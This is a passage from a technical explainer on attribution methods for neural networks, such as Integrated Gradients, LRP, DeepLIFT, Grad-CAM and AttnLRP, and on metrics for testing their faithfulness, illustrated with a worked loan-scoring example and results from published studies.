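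When the output is saturated, completeness can shrink a feature's attribution even as its contribution to the logit grows. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a sigmoid of x1 + x2 with a baseline of (0, 0). At (50, 0), x1 gets the whole increase of 0.5 in the output. At (100, 100), the two features share the same increase and get 0.25 each, although each adds 100 to the logit, twice what x1 added at (50, 0). This is another reason they recommend explaining the logit.

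Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to find faults in trained models. A model that classified questions by answer type had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms in a molecule had identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine atom and bond information. These findings are persuasive because people could check the faults without relying on the scores.

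### Why the scores equal Shapley values here

The scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3 are also the applicant's Shapley values. Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 why the two calculations agree for formulas of this kind.

Suppose each feature joins at a random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Every order of joining is then equally likely. If income joins at time α, low debt is already present with probability α, so income's expected contribution is 0.5α. The gradient for income at the point (α, α, α) is also 0.5α. Averaging this contribution over all joining times gives income's Shapley value, and averaging the gradient along the line is the same calculation.

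The argument works for any table of on/off outputs if we fill in the values between 0 and 1 by treating each fraction as the probability that the feature is present and taking the average output. Owen called this formula the multilinear extension. The loan formula already has this form because it contains no squares or other powers of a feature.

Other formulas can match the table at all eight on/off inputs but produce different Integrated Gradients scores. If the joint term were 0.5·x1²·x2, the Shapley values would stay the same, but Integrated Gradients would give income 0.33 and low debt 0.17. These scores depend on how the model treats someone with half a steady income, and no such person exists in the data. Sundararajan and colleagues give another example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. At the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the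 first number all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each number half. The researchers consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

They also argue for the straight line. Any path from the baseline to the input along which no feature reverses direction yields scores that satisfy completeness, but the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. The Shapley value also treats them alike, by averaging over all the paths that change one feature at a time. Sarpong and Commey report that other researchers have developed paths that adapt to the model, gradually sharpen a blurred image or follow a generative model.

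### LRP and DeepLIFT

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) presents layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share, called relevance, among the units that fed into it. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer if we include the share that goes to the network's constants, called biases.

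The most common way of dividing relevance is the ε-rule. A unit that receives relevance R gives each of its inputs

(input value × weight)/(sum of all such products, plus the bias) × R

and a tiny constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero.

A small network with two layers can reproduce the loan table:

h = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

f = 0.1 + 0.5·h + 0.3·x3

For the applicant, h = 1 and f = 0.9. LRP first divides the 0.9 into 0.1 for the output's bias, 0.5 for h and 0.3 for credit history. It then divides the 0.5 at h. Income and low debt each contributed 1 to h, and the bias contributed −1, for a sum of 1. Income and low debt therefore get 0.5 each, and the bias gets −0.5. The final scores are 0.5 for income, 0.5 for low debt and 0.3 for credit history, the same as gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues explain that, in networks like this one, the original LRP rules always match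 gradient times input up to a scaling factor, apart from adjustments for numerical stability.

DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, passes back differences from a baseline instead. With the all-zero baseline, the input to h rises from −1 to 1 and h rises from 0 to 1. Because h changes half as much as its input, the multiplier at h is 0.5. Income's score is its change times the multipliers along its path to the output, or 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Low debt also scores 0.25 and credit history scores 0.3, for a total of 0.8.

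DeepLIFT also handles the saturated network from earlier. It gives each input 0.5 because it compares the output of 1 with the baseline output of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues group LRP with DeepLIFT as methods that overcome saturation, but LRP's ε-rule gives both inputs 0 here. The hidden unit is inactive, so all the relevance goes to the output's bias.

The version of DeepLIFT used so far, the Rescale rule, can miss features that work together, such as the two inputs to a network that outputs the smaller of two numbers. A second rule, RevealCancel, tracks positive and negative changes separately and, in that example, gives each number half the credit. Shrikumar and colleagues tested both rules on simulated DNA sequences, using a network trained to detect whether two short patterns were both present. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave one of the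 patterns a score of zero or less. Applying RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this.

LRP and DeepLIFT share a weakness that gradients don't have. Two networks can give the same output for every input and still get different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues use the following pair:

- max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2))
- max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Integrated Gradients satisfies implementation invariance, which requires that scores depend only on the function a network computes. SmoothGrad and SHAP also satisfy it, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

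How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone studying how a particular network reached its output might accept different explanations for two different calculations. A bank would find it harder to justify changing the reasons it gives a refused applicant because its engineers had rearranged the same formula.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2016. It produces a class activation map, a heatmap that shows which regions of an image support a particular class. It works on convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small filters. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a coarse grid, called a feature map, that shows where the filter's pattern appears.

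Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the gradient of the class score, averaged over all the cells in that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero. Suppose one map has an activation of 2 in the top left cell and a weight of 0.6, while another has an activation of 1 in the bottom right cell and a weight of −0.2. The heatmap shows 1.2 in the top left cell and 0 in the bottom right cell, where the total is −0.2.

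The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. In a typical network, a 224 × 224 pixel image has a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. Grad-CAM can therefore locate the animal or the snow but not the outline of an ear. Its scores don't satisfy completeness, and it leaves out evidence against the class.

Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the heatmap by a finer map from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that guided backpropagation can therefore miss features that lower the output.

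### Which models each method fits

| Method | Models | Baseline | The scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Any differentiable model | None | No fixed total |
| Gradient times input | Any differentiable model | Zero | No fixed total |
| Integrated Gradients | Any differentiable model | The user's choice | Prediction minus baseline prediction |
| LRP (ε-rule) | Networks with a rule for every layer | Zero | Prediction, counting the biases |
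| DeepLIFT | Networks with a rule for every layer | The user's choice | Prediction minus baseline prediction |
| Grad-CAM | Convolutional networks | None | No fixed total |

For images, all of these methods except Grad-CAM can score individual pixels. For text, swapping one word for another has no gradient, so software scores each number in a token's embedding and usually adds these up into one score per token. The smaller version of BERT, for example, represents each token with 768 numbers. *What is relevant in a text document?* used LRP to score words for a convolutional network and for a simpler classifier based on word counts.

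On tabular data, these methods work for neural networks and logistic regression but not for tree ensembles. A decision tree's output is constant between thresholds and jumps at each one, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Integrated Gradients would give every feature a score of 0, even if the prediction differed greatly from the baseline prediction. TreeSHAP is the usual choice for tree ensembles.

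All of these methods also require access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply them to a language model that a company offers only through an online interface.

### Baselines for pixels, words and columns

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has no signal and a prediction near zero, and they use a black image for image classifiers. But Integrated Gradients multiplies each average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline, black pixels always score 0. They would score 0 even if a classifier recognised pandas by their black patches.

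A white baseline would cause the same problem for white pixels. Averaging the scores from both baselines is a compromise. Suppose a pixel ranges from 0 for black to 1 for white, and darkening it always raises the output at a rate of 1. A black pixel then scores 0 against the black baseline, 1 against the white one and 0.5 on average. Sarpong and Commey list the average input, a blurred image and samples from the training data as other common baselines. A blurred image differs little from the original in smooth areas, so those areas tend to get low scores, much as uniform superpixels do in LIME.

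For text, the usual baseline is an embedding of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a word with no importance. Padding and mask tokens are alternatives, but neither represents the absence of a word. Padding tokens make short texts as long as the others in a batch, and models normally ignore them, so a padding token in the middle of a sentence is an unfamiliar input. BERT's mask token marks a word that is present but hidden.

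In a table, zero may be a real and important value. Suppose that a model's score falls by 0.2 for each missed payment and the average applicant has missed 1.5. For an applicant with no missed payments, that column gets an attribution of 0 if the baseline is zero, but −0.2 × (0 − 1.5) = 0.3 if the baseline is the average. The zero baseline therefore leaves out one of the strongest parts of the application. Many developers rescale columns so that the average becomes zero, in which case an all-zero baseline represents an average applicant. The same default baseline can therefore lead to different explanations, depending on how developers prepared the data.

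Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask what they want to measure differences against. For DNA, they compared against either the typical frequencies of the four letters or several shuffled copies of the sequence. Shuffled copies suit questions about patterns in the sequence, because shuffling keeps the letters but destroys those patterns.

### Attention weights as explanations

Most current language models are transformers, whose tokens exchange information through attention. For each token, the model assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on. The weights add up to 1, and the model uses them to compute a weighted sum of those tokens' value vectors, which hold the information to pass on. The weights look like attributions because they seem to divide credit among the tokens.

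*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces the dispute over using attention weights as explanations to two papers from 2019. Jain and Wallace challenged whether the weights are faithful explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied by clarifying when the weights can be informative.

One objection is that an attention weight shows how much of a value vector the model uses, but not what the vector contains. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, less than the 0.5 from a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. Attention weights are also the same whichever output we want to explain, so they can't separate evidence for one class from evidence for another. And they leave out the feed-forward layers, where researchers have found that language models store factual knowledge, as Achtibat and colleagues note.

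Attention rollout, introduced in 2020, traces information back to the input by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers, but it ignores the value vectors and feed-forward layers. Later versions weight the attention by gradients, which makes the scores specific to one output.

### How AttnLRP handles a transformer

Early attempts to apply LRP to transformers left out parts of the network. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that one implementation from 2022 didn't pass relevance through the feed-forward blocks. AttnLRP keeps the ε-rule for ordinary linear layers and adds rules for the operations that it can't handle:

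- Multiplication: when two numbers are multiplied, each gets half the relevance of the product. This divides relevance between the attention weights and the value vectors.
- Softmax: this function turns raw attention scores into weights that add up to 1. AttnLRP approximates it by a straight line and lets a bias term absorb what the line doesn't explain.
- Normalisation: transformers repeatedly rescale their internal vectors to a standard size. AttnLRP treats the scaling factor as a constant and passes the relevance through unchanged.

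In the loan model, the product 0.5·x1·x2 has a relevance of 0.5. The multiplication rule splits this equally, giving income and low debt the familiar 0.25 each. Achtibat and colleagues derive the rule from the Shapley value with a baseline of zero.

Suppose a softmax converts two raw scores, 2 and 0, into attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, AttnLRP gives the first raw score 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second 0. The bias absorbs the other 0.76. Achtibat and colleagues justify the bias by noting that a softmax returns equal, nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero.

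The normalisation rule is needed because doubling a vector has almost no effect once the network has rescaled it. Gradient times input would therefore give the vector a total score near zero and assign over 99% of the relevance to the bias.

AttnLRP also scores units inside the network. For a prompt about where ice bears live, Achtibat and colleagues traced the small language model Phi-1.5's answer, "Arctic", to a unit that responds to text about cold. When they switched this unit off and strongly amplified another one associated with sweets, the model wrote about a candy store. They could therefore steer the output, but because they changed both units together, the experiment doesn't show how much the cold unit mattered.

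*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) rules to the basic operations that software records when it computes gradients, so developers don't have to reimplement LRP for each type of network. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP to a forecasting transformer and averages the absolute scores over many inputs to measure each variable's overall importance.

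### Results from 2025 and 2026

You et al. found that AttnLRP violates implementation invariance too. For the product x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), which is 24, AttnLRP gives scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies the last two first. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 8 each in both cases.

They confirmed the problem on simplified attention networks that classified handwritten digits. Two networks computed the same function but did the multiplications in a different order, and the correlation between their AttnLRP scores was only 0.79. These networks had no softmax. A softmax between the multiplications prevents this reordering, so the experiment doesn't show how much the problem affects real transformers.

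You and colleagues also compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, a simpler method from 2022 that treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the value vectors. They fine-tuned BERT on short film-review sentences and on full-length reviews, then measured how well each method's scores correlated with those from occlusion. They also removed tokens in order of their scores. The removal score below is the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first. Higher is better.

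| | Sentences: correlation with occlusion | Sentences: removal score | Reviews: correlation with occlusion | Reviews: removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

You and colleagues conclude that passing relevance through the softmax is a major source of error, particularly in the middle and later layers. This assumes that occlusion is the right standard. On full-length reviews, occlusion's removal score was less than half of either LRP method's, probably because long reviews are repetitive and deleting one word changes little. The gap between the two LRP methods was large only for the short sentences. The results show that AttnLRP and occlusion measure different things, but not which one describes BERT better.

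Attribution is harder for models that write out their reasoning before answering, because a word in the prompt may affect the answer through that reasoning. A method that scores only the direct link between prompt and answer can miss this effect. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, studied this in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes images and text. In one example, the evidence was a police officer's cap, which direct attribution ranked 164th among 176 image patches. Following the strongest route through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all the routes raised it to 2nd.

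They also found that existing methods ranked words far above image patches. When the model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, two of the methods put no image patch among their top ten tokens, which included punctuation and the letters of the answer options.

VTRACE adds up all the routes and then rescales the image scores. To choose the scale, it measures how much less likely the model's response becomes without the image, without the text and without both. If the response's log probability falls by 2, 3 and 4 respectively, the Shapley values are 1.5 for the image and 2.5 for the text, so the image patches share 37.5% of the total.

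Yuan and colleagues tested the methods on six sets of visual reasoning problems by removing or restoring tokens in order of their scores. During removal, the response kept on average 0.18 of its likelihood with VTRACE's ranking, 0.24 with AttnLRP's and 0.29 with attention rollout's (lower is better). AttnLRP therefore still did better than attention weights on a recent model. VTRACE had some advantage because its rescaling step measures the same kind of likelihood as the test, but it also did best when the researchers ranked only image patches, where rescaling has no effect.

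The comparison didn't include Integrated Gradients or the plain gradient. In it, AttnLRP's single backward pass needed 87 GB of memory for a sequence of about 3,000 tokens, compared with 31 GB for VTRACE.

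## Measuring faithfulness by changing the input

Most tests of faithfulness change the input and compare the model's response with the attribution. Deleting a word with a high score, for example, should lower the output more than deleting a word with a low score. Such a test needs no human judgement and no prior knowledge of how the model works. But whoever runs it must decide which features to change, what to replace them with and which response counts as evidence for the attribution. These decisions can determine which attribution method scores best.

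### The main metrics

In the formulas below, f(x) is the output for the class that the model predicted on the original input, and S is the set of top-k features. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from ERASER, a benchmark for language tasks that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without S)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(S alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the output should fall when the important words are removed. It should also have low sufficiency, despite the name, because the important words alone should keep the output high. DeYoung and colleagues compute both metrics for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results.

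Deletion and insertion curves, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced along with RISE, use the whole ranking. The deletion test sets an image's pixels to zero in order of their scores, highest first, and plots the output after each step. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order. The area under the curve should be small for deletion and large for insertion. A related metric, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is the average drop over the first L steps:

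AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] × Σ [f(x) − f(x without the top k features)], for k = 0 to L

PGI and PGU test an explanation by adding random noise to features instead of removing them. PGI (prediction gap on important features) is the average absolute change in the output when noise is added to the features the explanation ranks highest, and PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features) is the average when noise is added to the others. A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. Both metrics use the absolute change, so a feature that pushes the output down counts as much as one that pushes it up.

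All of these metrics use only the order of the scores. Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also uses their size:

infidelity = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I is a random change to the input, φ is the list of scores, and E is the average over the changes. The term I·φ is the drop that the attribution predicts. For an applicant whose features are all 1, with a baseline of 0, this is the sum of the removed features' scores. For other inputs, I contains the size of each change, so each score in φ must represent the change in output per unit change in the feature. Scores that already include the feature's value, such as gradient times input, must be converted first. Lower infidelity is better, and 0 means that every prediction was exact.

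Faithfulness correlation is measured over random sets of n features. It is the correlation between the sum of each set's scores and the drop in output when the baseline replaces those features. High values are good. With n = 1, the metric is often called the faithfulness estimate. Doubling every score changes the infidelity but not the correlation.

Yeh and colleagues pair infidelity with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution when the input moves by no more than a small distance r:

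max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

This measures stability, not faithfulness, but the two can improve together. Yeh and colleagues show that a moderate amount of averaging over nearby inputs can lower both an attribution's sensitivity and its infidelity.

### The metrics on the running example

Occlusion gives the loan applicant scores of 0.5 for income, 0.5 for low debt and 0.3 for credit history. Her Shapley values for the same features are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3. The table compares the two lists, putting income before debt because they tie in both.

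| Metric | Good values | Occlusion | Shapley | Better list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top feature | High | 0.5 | 0.3 | Occlusion |
| Comprehensiveness, top two | High | 0.5 | 0.8 | Shapley |
| Sufficiency, top feature | Low | 0.8 | 0.5 | Shapley |
| Sufficiency, top two | Low | 0.3 | 0.5 | Occlusion |
| Area under the deletion curve | Low | 0.43 | 0.40 | Shapley |
| Area under the insertion curve | High | 0.40 | 0.43 | Shapley |
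| Infidelity, single removals | Low | 0 | 0.042 | Occlusion |
| Infidelity, all eight subsets | Low | 0.063 | 0.031 | Shapley |
| Faithfulness correlation, n = 1 | High | 1 | −1 | Occlusion |
| Faithfulness correlation, n = 2 | High | −1 | 1 | Shapley |

Occlusion ranks income as the top feature. Removing income lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.4, a drop of 0.5, but keeping only income gives 0.1, which is 0.8 below the original output. The top feature by Shapley value is credit history. Removing it lowers the output by only 0.3, but keeping it alone gives 0.4, which is 0.5 below the original output. Occlusion therefore scores better on comprehensiveness, and Shapley values score better on sufficiency.

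Removing two features reverses both conclusions. Occlusion's top two features are income and debt, and removing both lowers the model's output no more than removing income alone. The top two in the Shapley ranking are credit history and income, and removing them leaves only low debt, which adds nothing to the output by itself.

The Shapley scores predict a drop of 0.25 when income is removed, but the real drop is 0.5. They make the same error of 0.25 for every subset that removes exactly one of income and debt. Four of the eight subsets do this, so the infidelity, or average squared error, is 4 × 0.0625/8 = 0.031. Occlusion predicts the drop correctly for six subsets but overestimates it by 0.5 for the two that remove both income and debt, so its infidelity is 2 × 0.25/8 = 0.063. If only single removals are counted, occlusion makes no errors, and the infidelity of the Shapley scores is 2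 × 0.0625/3 = 0.042.

The table contains no sampling noise, and each list is correct by its own definition. The result depends on how many features the test removes, and users rarely know the right number in advance.

### When a metric repeats the explainer's own calculation

Occlusion scores each feature by how much the model's output drops when that feature alone is removed. Infidelity over single removals compares the scores with those same drops, so occlusion gets a perfect 0. This result shows only that the scores were computed correctly.

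Yeh and colleagues prove that several explainers match a version of infidelity in this way:

| Change to the input | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature | Gradient |
| Removing one feature | Occlusion |
| Removing random subsets with KernelSHAP's weights | Shapley values |
| Moving every feature to the baseline at once | Any attribution that satisfies completeness |

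For some of these, the match holds after multiplying the scores by the size of the change. Yeh and colleagues present the result as a way to unify existing explainers and design new ones. For images, they suggest removing random square patches, because removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain. But the result also means that the choice of changes determines which explainer scores best.

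An explainer can be built to suit a metric. When all eight subsets in the loan model are equally likely, the scores with the lowest infidelity are about (0.31, 0.31, 0.36), with an infidelity of 0.020, which is better than either list in the table. But these scores add up to 0.99 instead of 0.8, and they contain no information about the model that the other lists lack.

Partial overlaps between an attribution method and its test are harder to notice. SPEX, for example, learns from random masks and was tested on new random masks, which gives it an advantage. Similarly, if the test blacks out pixels, an Integrated Gradients attribution with a black baseline has an advantage over one with a blurred baseline.

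Using the same input changes in the explainer and the test does no harm when the user's question determines those changes. If a lender wants to know how far an applicant's score would fall without any one feature, occlusion measures this by definition. But its perfect result on the test is not evidence that it is more faithful in general.

### The off-distribution objection

Removing features can create an input unlike the data the model was trained on. The output may then drop because the altered input is unusual rather than because the removed features were important.

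The model g = 11·x1 − 10·x2 from the discussion of Shapley values is an extreme case. In its data, x1 and x2 are always equal, so its output is always 0 or 1. For someone with both features, setting x1 to 0 changes the output from 1 to −10. The comprehensiveness of x1 is therefore 11, although the outputs for any two people in the data differ by at most 1.

Image classifiers can fail almost completely on altered inputs that still contain plenty of information. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested ResNet-50, a standard network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant, accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks trained on such images reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels were enough to classify most images. Most of the original network's drop in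 accuracy therefore came from its unfamiliarity with the altered images.

A comparison can be unfair even when every explainer faces the same removal procedure, because the strangeness of the altered image depends on the pattern of missing pixels as well as their number. One explainer may pick out scattered dots and another a solid patch, and one pattern may disrupt a network much more than the other. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) found that a plain removal test sometimes rated completely random explanations above good ones.

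### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR, short for remove and retrain. It has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A steeper fall in accuracy means a better ranking. The new network, unlike the original, trained on images like the altered test images.

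Retraining takes a lot of computing time. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods at five levels of removal on three data sets and trained five networks for each combination, or 1,350 networks in total.

More fundamentally, ROAR tests a different model from the one the attribution explains. Suppose a model uses only x1, and x2 is always a copy of x1. An explainer correctly ranks x1 first. When ROAR removes x1 and retrains, the new model learns to use x2 instead, so accuracy doesn't fall and the correct attribution looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once every copy is gone. They argue that a drop in accuracy is good evidence that the original model used the removed features, while no drop is ambiguous. *GANMEX* (2020) goes further, concluding that ROAR mainly measures how well an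 explainer finds the key features of the data set.

To support ROAR, Hooker and colleagues demonstrated this difficulty on generated data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell as soon as they removed the first features without retraining the model, which made the bad ranking look good, but when they retrained it, accuracy held until they reached the informative features.

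But all 16 features shared a large random disturbance. A linear model can use the uninformative features to estimate this disturbance and subtract it, so the original model probably did depend on them. If so, the test without retraining correctly identified the features the model used, while the test with retraining identified those that were informative in the data.

### Information in the shape of the gap

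Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed area. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explainer highlights the object, and the test blanks it out. The new network can then get every answer right from the position of the blank. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the good explainer scores badly.

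They separate the two sources of information with the identity

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

where x′ is the altered image, C is the class and M is the mask, the map of removed pixels. I(A; B) is mutual information, which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and the terms with a vertical bar measure the same thing when the variable after the bar is already known. The left-hand side limits the accuracy that a new network can reach. The test is meant to measure the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information in the mask's shape, and the third offsets it. If a flat fill colour makes the mask visible, the third term is zero and nothing offsets the leak.

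Rong and colleagues therefore try to make the mask hard to detect. Their method, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little random noise. They found that, with this filling, skipping the retraining did not change the results significantly. Skipping it cuts computing time by up to 99% and lets users test the original model.

If the neighbouring pixels are enough to predict what was in the gap, filling it restores some of the evidence that the test was supposed to remove. An important pixel in a smooth area may then appear not to matter.

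ROAR and ROAD are also both biased toward smooth attributions. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each photograph in a dataset of 200 bird species, without using an explainer to choose the pixels. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy when they removed random pixels, but only 28% when they removed one random rectangle. Neither mask depended on a model, but the rectangle destroyed more of the information in the picture.

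They then blurred real attribution maps in two ways that used no information about the image or the model. They made 81 comparisons for each combination of test and blur, covering three data sets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal.

| Test | Local maximum filter improved the result | Gaussian blur improved the result |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

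Processing a map in this way can't add information about the model, so Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR result doesn't prove that a map is more informative. In their example, x1 and x2 are independent coin flips, the label equals x1, and an attribution selects whichever feature a model relies on. If the model relies on x2, removing x2 leaves x1, which still determines the label. A fixed rule that always selects x1 gives no information about the model but gets a better ROAR result.

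But the blurring experiment doesn't prove that the blurred maps were less faithful. Averaging noisy scores adds no information, but it can make the map a better guide to the region the network uses. Yeh and colleagues found a similar benefit when they averaged attributions over nearby inputs. The comparison of random masks is clearer evidence of bias, because random masks are unrelated to any model.

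### Fine-tuning on random gaps

F-Fidelity, a method by Zheng and colleagues, fine-tunes the original model once on inputs with random parts missing, instead of training a separate network for each explainer. Because these masks don't depend on any explainer, their shapes can't reveal the class.

The test then removes a random selection of the top-scoring features instead of all of them. If the explanation contains s of the input's n features, the number removed is

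the smaller of α·s and β·n

where α is the share of the explanation to remove and β is the largest share of the input that was missing during fine-tuning. For an image with 1,000 pixels, an explanation of 400 pixels, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the first number is 200 and the second is 100, so the test removes 100. This limit keeps the altered images similar to those in the fine-tuning. The result is the fall in accuracy, averaged over many random selections, and a large fall is good. A companion test removes features from outside the explanation, and there a small fall is good.

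To compare metrics, Zheng and colleagues took an attribution, replaced increasing shares of it with random noise and checked whether each metric ranked the versions from least to most noisy. The table gives rank correlations for tests that removed the top-ranked pixels from small photographs. The correlation is −1 if the metric ranks the versions perfectly and +1 if it reverses their order. SmoothGrad-Squared is a variant of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them.

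| Metric | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Random partial removal without fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to information leaking through the mask and possible problems in training the new networks. In the opposite test, which kept the top pixels and removed the rest, every metric recovered the correct order on these data sets. On short film-review sentences, with an older type of language network, plain removal worked as well as F-Fidelity. The off-distribution problem therefore depends on the model, the data and the direction of the test.

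The experiment assumes that the original attribution is good, because adding noise to a useless map wouldn't make it worse. It also tests large differences, so a metric that can detect 20% of random noise may still fail to separate two good explainers. Fine-tuning changes a model less than retraining from scratch, but the test still measures the fine-tuned model, not the original.

Zheng and colleagues also propose a way to choose the size of an explanation. They prove that, if features fall into tiers of importance and an explainer ranks them correctly, the F-Fidelity result rises as the explanation grows to include the whole top tier. The result falls once the explanation is large enough for the limit on removals to apply. The turning point can therefore indicate how many features matter, but only if the explainer already ranks them correctly.

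### Soft masks and models trained with gaps

For text, researchers can remove part of a token instead of all of it. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) uses soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency alongside the ordinary versions. These metrics mask part of each token's embedding in proportion to its score. For example, if a token in the smaller version of BERT has a rescaled score of 0.25, soft comprehensiveness masks about a quarter of the 768 numbers in its embedding. No word disappears completely, and the user doesn't have to choose k.

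Dhaini and colleagues cite earlier work that found the soft versions more accurate. But an embedding with a quarter of its numbers missing doesn't correspond to any word either, so the input may still be unfamiliar to the model. The result also depends on how the software rescales the scores, because two attributions with the same ranking can mask very different amounts of text.

A more thorough solution is to train the model to handle inputs with parts missing before explaining it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) did this for RoBERTa, a model related to BERT. Its training procedure, masked fine-tuning, did not reduce performance on any of 16 data sets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked inputs were no longer off-distribution. Unlike the model in F-Fidelity, the fine-tuned model is also the one people use, so the explanation is tested on the same model it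 explains.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a much larger text generator, Steerling-8B. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore hidden tokens. During training, the hidden share varies from none to all of the text, so gaps are a normal part of the model's input. They report average benchmark results within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. The gap can't be attributed to masking alone, because Steerling-8B also has extra components for explaining its outputs and was trained with less computation.

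These approaches can't be used on a finished model that its owner can't or won't retrain. They also change the effect of removing a word, because a model trained with gaps learns to use the remaining words to compensate for the missing one. This resembles the conditional value function in Shapley methods. If x2 is a copy of x1 and the model can use x2 instead, masking x1 has no effect, even if the model relies on x1 when both are present. The gaps that an explainer creates are also not random, so a model that has seen many random gaps may still rarely have seen a review in which every opinion word is missing.

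### Do the metrics agree?

Studies comparing faithfulness metrics have mostly found that the metrics disagree. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, to metrics for image attributions. Rong and colleagues describe the agreement between metrics in that study as "alarmingly low". *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, from 2023, found similar disagreement for tabular classifiers and concluded that users have no clear basis for choosing the most faithful explanation. Sarpong and Commey add that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible results about which explainer is most faithful.

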